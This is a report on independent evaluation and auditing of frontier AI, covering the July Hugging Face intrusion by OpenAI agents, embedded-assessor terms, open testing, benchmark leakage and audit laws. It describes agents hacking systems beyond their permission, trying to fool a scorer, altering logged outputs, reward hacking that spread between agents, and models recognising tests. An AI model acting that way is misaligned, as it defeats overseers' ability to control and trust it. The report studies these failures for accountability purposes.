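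OpenAI differs with METR and Redwood on why the agents attacked. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers, within hours of discovering one another. By their account, the agents lacked a way to pass the automated scorer's check that they had obtained the answers legitimately, and were looking for data at Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't actually running the check the agents were trying to defeat.

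Hiding the answers better might have prevented the attack if the agents were trying to get them. If the agents were instead trying to fool the scorer, this would have made little difference, and their belief that someone was checking for cheating may even have encouraged them to go further.

The reports also seem to conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. OpenAI may have been referring to attempts during training, or to a different set of logs. A company that plans to rely on monitoring needs to know which account is correct, and someone who read only OpenAI's report would not have known about the apparent conflict.

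Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents. METR's report describes them but doesn't reproduce the full text. In them, OpenAI told each agent to use one weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail.

OpenAI covered much that the outside evaluators could not, and its report describes several missed warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, repaired it and resumed its hacking tests two days later. It did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

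OpenAI also looked for causes in the models' training. Some agents had earned rewards for cheating or for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and both behaviors became more common as training went on. An outsider could hardly have discovered this without access to the training records.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* calls outside tests a supplement to the company's own, and in a questionnaire published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI called them "an additional layer of validation". The two reports on the Hugging Face attack support this view. The company knew things about its training and its security response that three visitors could not have learned in six days, and the visitors corrected or complicated the company's account of what the agents were doing. However, outside tests can check the company's work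 only where the two overlap, and OpenAI had kept the overlap small.

### The questions nobody outside could ask

The main criticism of the inquiry is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, invited the investigators, fixed the dates it covered, agreed the questions and controlled the redactions. The missed warning of 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July both fell within those dates, but the questions were about the agents, so the team did not assess the people responsible for either.

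METR's inquiry also did not cover OpenAI's claims about its repairs. The company reported that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents less than a hundredth as likely to compromise systems they weren't supposed to touch. If this is right, customers have much less to worry about than the July attack suggests. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers, so its work was closer to a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms.

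METR's report under these terms was still unflattering. It described hundreds of OpenAI's agents organising themselves to attack another company, and quoted their reasoning. OpenAI limited direct quotations to thirty, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of the main model's training. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

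Besides the redactions, OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the team changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR said in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies and had not wanted to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. Few auditors in any industry would admit this in writing. An accident investigator with legal powers, like the NTSB, can be blunter because an airline can't respond to a harsh report by shutting the NTSB out of the next crash investigation.

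### The autumn agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same access on 12 September. Both companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

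Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can, however, require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

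A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Between them they will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Apollo and Transluce have published parts of their terms, which are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

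| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Whether models try to subvert oversight during training, testing and internal use | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Limited by agreed rules, with pre-approved staff to talk to | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
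| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on the work | Own editorial control, but OpenAI can redact, and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

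The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. The main model in the July attack was internal-only and accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published most of its August report.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to the committee. Someone with authority over OpenAI will therefore see the evidence, even if the public doesn't. But the committee is part of the same organisation, and none of the evaluators can stop either company from training or releasing a model.

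Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader project, with six people assessing OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. Similarly, the Boeing employees who certified its aircraft could approach the FAA directly only on narrow technical points. An engineer with a serious concern is unlikely to raise it if management has to be told first.

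Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the programme falls short of what Altman had promised, a conclusion the published terms support.

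OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. In September it had published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give software companies time to repair a weakness before publishing it, because earlier publication helps attackers. The case for delay is much weaker when a finding concerns a company's judgement or its models' honesty, and a delay that lasted beyond a model's release would leave customers using it without the warning.

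### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's first major report after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

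Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is commercial, but it can also be about safety, because a report on the dangers of rapid progress should not help rivals progress faster. Anthropic similarly argues that it needs outside evaluators because publishing some of its safety information would help malicious users or competitors. It lets the evaluators see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions instead.

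This is independent assessment with very little openness. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might interpret the evidence differently, but can't see it. Readers are in roughly the same position as doctors who had only the 2003 article on Tamiflu, except that METR has no product to sell and told readers what was missing.

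The report was still useful. According to NPR, it raised concern about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation.

One remedy would be to let a second evaluator see the same evidence and publish its own conclusion. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face would have a strong motive to look carefully at Anthropic's agents because it was the victim of another developer's.

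### Who evaluates, and who they know

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. The comparison with bank supervisors therefore fails, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

The concern about staffing is well founded. Three people investigated the July attack, and six outside evaluators work at Anthropic, which employs thousands. The FAA office overseeing Boeing was heavily outnumbered too, and it missed the most important facts about MCAS. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so one small organisation is examining two leading developers. This lets it compare them, but any blind spot it has will affect its work at both.

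Gyges's evidence on closeness comes mainly from METR's own disclosures. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to withdraw.

Funding overlaps too. Apollo and Redwood have both received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties don't show that any particular finding was wrong, but people who share friends, offices and donors may also share assumptions about which risks deserve attention and may be slow to suspect one another of bad faith.

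Applying the accountants' rule strictly would exclude many of the people who know how to do this work, because the field is young and small and much of its expertise comes from the companies or the groups around them. Large consulting firms have more staff and fewer friendships of this kind, but they can have commercial conflicts. Accenture, for example, also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict through its consulting work for Enron.

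Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criteria better than the auditors in Gujarat did, since it takes no fees from the companies for its assessments. But it can't evaluate an internal model without the developer's permission, and the prospect of future access may give a research group as much reason to please the company as the prospect of future contracts gave those auditors.

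METR complained about how much time OpenAI had given it to assess o3. Less than four months later, OpenAI let METR assess GPT-5, and it invited METR back after the Hugging Face attack. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access, but it is less clear what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a company should not release its most valuable model.

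## Open testing of AI models by independent researchers

METR could read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it to. A researcher without an invitation can still test any publicly released model and publish the results without the developer's approval, though nobody has to act on them.

### What a researcher can reach without a contract

Most leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own computers, and customers send the model text and receive answers. A researcher with an ordinary account can run thousands of prompts automatically, or give the model tools and watch how it behaves as an agent.

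Experiments of this kind can be large. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how AI agents pick up reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, and Vaid registered the plans in advance, as drug companies must for many trials. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

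OpenAI's agents had shared a message board before they attacked Hugging Face. Vaid's experiments make it more plausible that contact with one another made those agents behave worse, but can't establish that it did.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers of closed models often don't disclose a model's size, design or training data. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the request, or the app cut off the answer. The developer can also change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the test on the same version.

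Open-weight models are much easier to study than closed ones because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A researcher can keep one version indefinitely, examine its internal activity, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. But researchers can't tell from the weights what the developer did in training, and a finding about an open-weight model may not hold for a closed one.

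Outsiders have no access to a company's unreleased models, internal uses of AI, training records or monitoring systems. The July attack involved all of these, so no amount of testing by customers would have uncovered it.

### Shared tools and public records

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free, open-source framework for testing language models, in 2024. A test written in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer that grades the answers. Researchers can run the same test on another company's model by changing little more than the model's name, and Inspect logs each run so others can examine it. Shared software makes a test much easier to repeat, though it doesn't improve a badly designed one.

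The institute also publishes results. In July 2026 it reported that five frontier models had all cheated on hacking tasks, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Some looked up solutions on the internet, and others attacked unrelated systems or probed the test software for the answer. CyberScoop reports that fewer than half of the models called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, so the researchers suspected that the cause was how developers train the models.

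Other projects collect incidents from real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 complaints from public posts. The complaints are unverified. A language model sorted them, rating 121 as severe and 1,468 as harmless. The collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks went well, but it may suggest what to test next.

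### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

The security company Gray Swan launched the most ambitious public scoreboard so far, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and reports on 78 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using repeated runs of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated work environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

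| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Differences among the leaders are less certain, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Google's models span most of the range, so a buyer can infer little about a particular model from its developer alone.

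Gray Swan publishes its results for anyone to reuse but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Other researchers can reanalyse the results but can't repeat the tests, so the tracker doesn't qualify as open-science testing.

Gray Swan also does business with the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), published when the company raised $40 million in May 2026, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers and sells businesses software that blocks attacks on AI models. A public record of how easily models go wrong is good advertising for that software. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

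Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, which has the final say on whether the company releases a model (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test.

None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured anyone. Gray Swan is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model did worst on its test of hidden malicious instructions, failing in 94.3 percent of cases over 15 attacks. But readers have to take the cheating scenarios on trust. The easiest way to settle the doubt would be for someone with no ties to OpenAI to write similar scenarios and see whether the ranking holds.

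### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

A researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime has to ask it to. Developers' terms of service usually forbid such requests, reasonably, because most people who make them aren't doing research. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers also feared lawsuits. A suspended academic can lose access to a model needed for other work, so a few suspensions can discourage many people.

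Longpre et al. concluded from discussions among themselves and with colleagues that fear also led some researchers to choose milder topics or to share serious findings only with friends. Companies ran programmes that gave selected researchers access, but applicants with contacts inside the company seemed more likely to be accepted. This evidence is informal, and researchers who gave up on a project are hard to count.

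The proposed remedy was a legal and technical "safe harbour". A company would promise not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting problems, and it would not suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to protect. Alternatively, it could keep its normal enforcement and give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

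More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The leading companies had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Yet Stanford HAI notes that none of the seven developers reviewed in the proposal gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which dealt with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Software companies have long had ways for people to report security holes, but someone who discovered that a chatbot gave dangerous advice often had nowhere to report it. The group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, reporting programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A shared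 system matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

The 2024 proposal has been only partly adopted. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith testing as authorised and grant limited exemptions from their usual restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise not to take legal action against researchers, and to support them if someone else does, CyberScoop reports. This covers most of the proposal's legal half, but only at companies that sign up, and it is unclear how many leading developers have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for secure channels through which outsiders can report problems,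 according to Enterprise Security Tech.

People who want permission to attack AI models can enter a competition. Gray Swan has run 19 competitions since 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the latest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and about 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. However, the organiser chooses the models and the targets, and Gray Swan uses the successful attacks to train its own products.

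### Published questions that leak into training

Testers who follow open-science practice publish their questions, but AI developers train their models on text from the internet, which can then include those questions. The best-documented case of this problem is SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming ability. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software, each paired with automated checks of the solution. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and used tests like it to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously capable.

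OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems. In another case, a model supplied a setting that the checks required but the problem never mentioned, and its reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes.

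The audit also found errors that lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its older models had often failed, and 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had serious faults. Some checks rejected correct answers because they required a particular function name that the problem didn't give. The faulty problems made up about 16 percent of the whole test, so a model with no inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

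OpenAI sells some of the models this test ranks, so it has a stake in how the test is judged. But Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, also calls it flawed in *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The leading models' scores on its public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

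Keeping test questions secret, as Gray Swan does, is an obvious precaution, but OpenAI could find these faults only because the questions were public. If a similar share of a private test were broken, buyers and regulators might rely on it for years without knowing. A tester could reduce that risk by letting a second group inspect the live questions in confidence, and by publishing each batch after retiring it.

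### Models that recognise a test

Secret questions don't help if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, as Volkswagen's cars did. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. The figure was 92 percent for the human comparison group and would be 50 percent for guessing.

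Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests. The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they changed their behaviour because of it. The agents in OpenAI's July test did change their behaviour, since METR found them trying to fool its scorer.

The best defence against a model recognising tests is to make them look like ordinary work. The most realistic material is the record of what customers ask, but the developer holds it, so outside testers have to invent their own. With an open-weight model, they can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, and try suppressing those signs to see whether its behaviour changes. With a closed model, only the developer or someone it gives access to can do that.

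### Results that would help an attacker

Unlike a toxicity study, which doesn't make a food ingredient more poisonous, a published prompt that gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot may well help somebody obtain them. The danger is greatest in biology, because one successful attacker could start an epidemic.

AI models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, according to Iraola Iribarren in *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors*. In the summer of 2025, a group called Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models also help novices carry out laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resembled the steps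 for building a virus from its genetic code. Half could use the internet and AI models, and half could use only the internet.

Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI and 6.6 percent of the group without it finished the central sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, but even this difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

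The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist. Too few people finished it to rule out a substantial benefit, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Repeating it would take months of laboratory time for each generation of models, so newer models will usually be on sale before the results are available.

Completion rates like these are fairly safe to publish. Publishing the participants' conversations with the models would be riskier, because they could show which questions got useful answers and where beginners went wrong. But other researchers would want those conversations to check whether the participants had used the AI well.

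Testers can publish part of such work in several ways. Gray Swan, for example, gives only success rates for attacks that seek help with biological weapons, such as 2.9 percent per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are useful but easy to misread, because the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2.9 percent chance, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

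A tester can also describe the method in full and demonstrate it on a harmless task of similar difficulty, while sending the dangerous details to the developer and a government laboratory. Testers can share data that other scientists need through controlled access, much like the platforms for patients' records from drug trials. In February 2026 researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere proposed similar controls for a small subset of new biological data that could help AI systems design dangerous viruses. Iraola Iribarren reports that they asked for tools to verify users and log how those users handle the data.

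Testers can also easily show that they haven't altered a withheld report. On the day they release the summary, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full report. Any later change to the report would produce a different code, so anyone who eventually reads it can check that it is the original, though not that its findings were right.

### What a finite set of tests can establish

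Depp argues in *Certified Uncertain* that no finite set of tests can show how a changing AI system will behave with every user, tool and update. Depp writes for the Committee for Justice, an American group that opposes requiring government approval before a model is released.

A finite number of tests can only put an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each request, and a tester runs *n* independent tests without a failure. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above about 0.3 percent. A model that handled ten million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times a day.

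Using test results to predict how a model will behave in real use assumes that the tests are a random sample of that use. They aren't if the model detects that it is being tested, or if customers connect it to tools the tester never tried. An update to the model can also make earlier results irrelevant.

Depp accepts that testing finds faults, and gives the July attack as an example. A single failure can prove that a safeguard doesn't work, so a regulator or a customer can turn down a model that fails even an incomplete test. A thousand passes can't prove that the safeguard works, but no drug trial or crash test covers every patient or every road either. Frequent changes to a model are a reason to test each version again. Independent researchers can do this for released models if the developer keeps each version available and unchanged for long enough.

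Depp relies more on a second argument against compulsory approval, that only large companies can afford mandatory audits, so the rules would protect companies already in the market. This is a reasonable worry about a licence, but it hardly applies to tests by independent researchers, because the developer doesn't pay for them or have to wait for the results.

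## Laws on independent AI audits in California, the US Congress and the European Union

An audit law can give testers a right to see company records, which independent researchers lack, and can require someone to respond to the results. Lawmakers have tried several versions, the first of which covered software that screens job applicants.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool picks 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and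 tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Wright and colleagues then had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and reported in 2024 that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may not use software the law covers. It applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces a person's decision, and each employer judges whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer was exempt or ignored the law.

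The city did little to check whether companies were complying. According to a 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the responsible city department received two complaints in about two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Rejected job applicants rarely know enough about the hiring software to complain, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

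### California's voluntary assessments

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a role for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028.

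Companies don't have to hire an IVO. A company that does may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. When choosing IVOs, the agency must consider whether they are free of the assessed company's control and manage their conflicts of interest. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law doesn't require anyone to publish an IVO's findings about a particular company.

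A company might volunteer for an audit because its customers ask for one or because it expects to be sued one day. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so the court decides how much weight to give it.

The first version of the bill offered companies much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described it as providing "civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application" that a private organisation had certified. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that, in a claim for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant could overcome that presumption. Because certification would have made developers harder to sue,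 a certifier could have attracted clients by being lenient.

By July 2026 the bill proposed a state commission instead. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the commission would have written two standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed those changes but still considered a state framework for IVOs premature.

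Dropping the liability shield made the bill better for the public, but dropping the standards weakened it, because IVOs will now propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. Two IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model, and a company could hire the one whose tests it expected to pass. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations. She still regards the laws as a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

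From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the state, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An academic who tests a public chatbot with a set of prompts would probably not have to register.

Registered auditors may not review their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody working on an audit may discuss a job with the company until the audit is over. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, but the legislature removed that rule, so auditors can still hope for a job offer soon after the audit ends. Licensed accountants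 satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's code, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

Registering doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. Applicants describe their services in up to 500 words, list the standards they use, and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. Auditors must state in their reports what they could not examine, but the reports go to the company. The public gets a list of auditors and a way to report misconduct. For a 2025 version of the bill, the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year to run this system, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

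### The FRONTIER Act's size tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require audits of the biggest AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the US House on 23 July 2026 with four other members. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

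The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

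Here is how the tiers would apply to two invented companies.

| | Larkspur | Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for its largest model | 3 × 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^26 operations |
| Revenue over three years | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | $18 billion | $12 billion |
| Tier | Large | Very large |
| Must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance audit | Every year | Every year |
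| Adequacy assessment by an IVO | Not required | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

Larkspur has used as much computing as Marlow and spent $6 billion more, but it avoids the more thorough assessment because its revenue is lower. The revenue test presumably protects companies that couldn't afford an IVO, which isn't a concern for a company that can spend $18 billion on AI development.

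The new official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train more dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own published rules, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether following those rules would reduce the risk enough.

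The difference between auditing compliance and assessing adequacy matters in cases like the monitoring alert that OpenAI's on-call staff let pass before the Hugging Face attack. If a company's framework said only that staff must review every alert, a compliance auditor would have to conclude that the company had followed its rules, but an adequacy assessor could ask why one employee's judgement was the only safeguard.

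The bill would require every large developer to write a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had complied. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would have access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needed, though the developer could require it to read the records on site and forbid it to take notes. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

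A very large developer would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including for models used only inside the company. It would send its reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate the findings before the government saw them. OpenAI, by contrast, commented on several drafts of METR's report.

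The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would fix any problems, and the IVO another seven to say whether the plan was good enough. If the IVO later learned something that overturned an earlier finding, it would have to report this within seven days.

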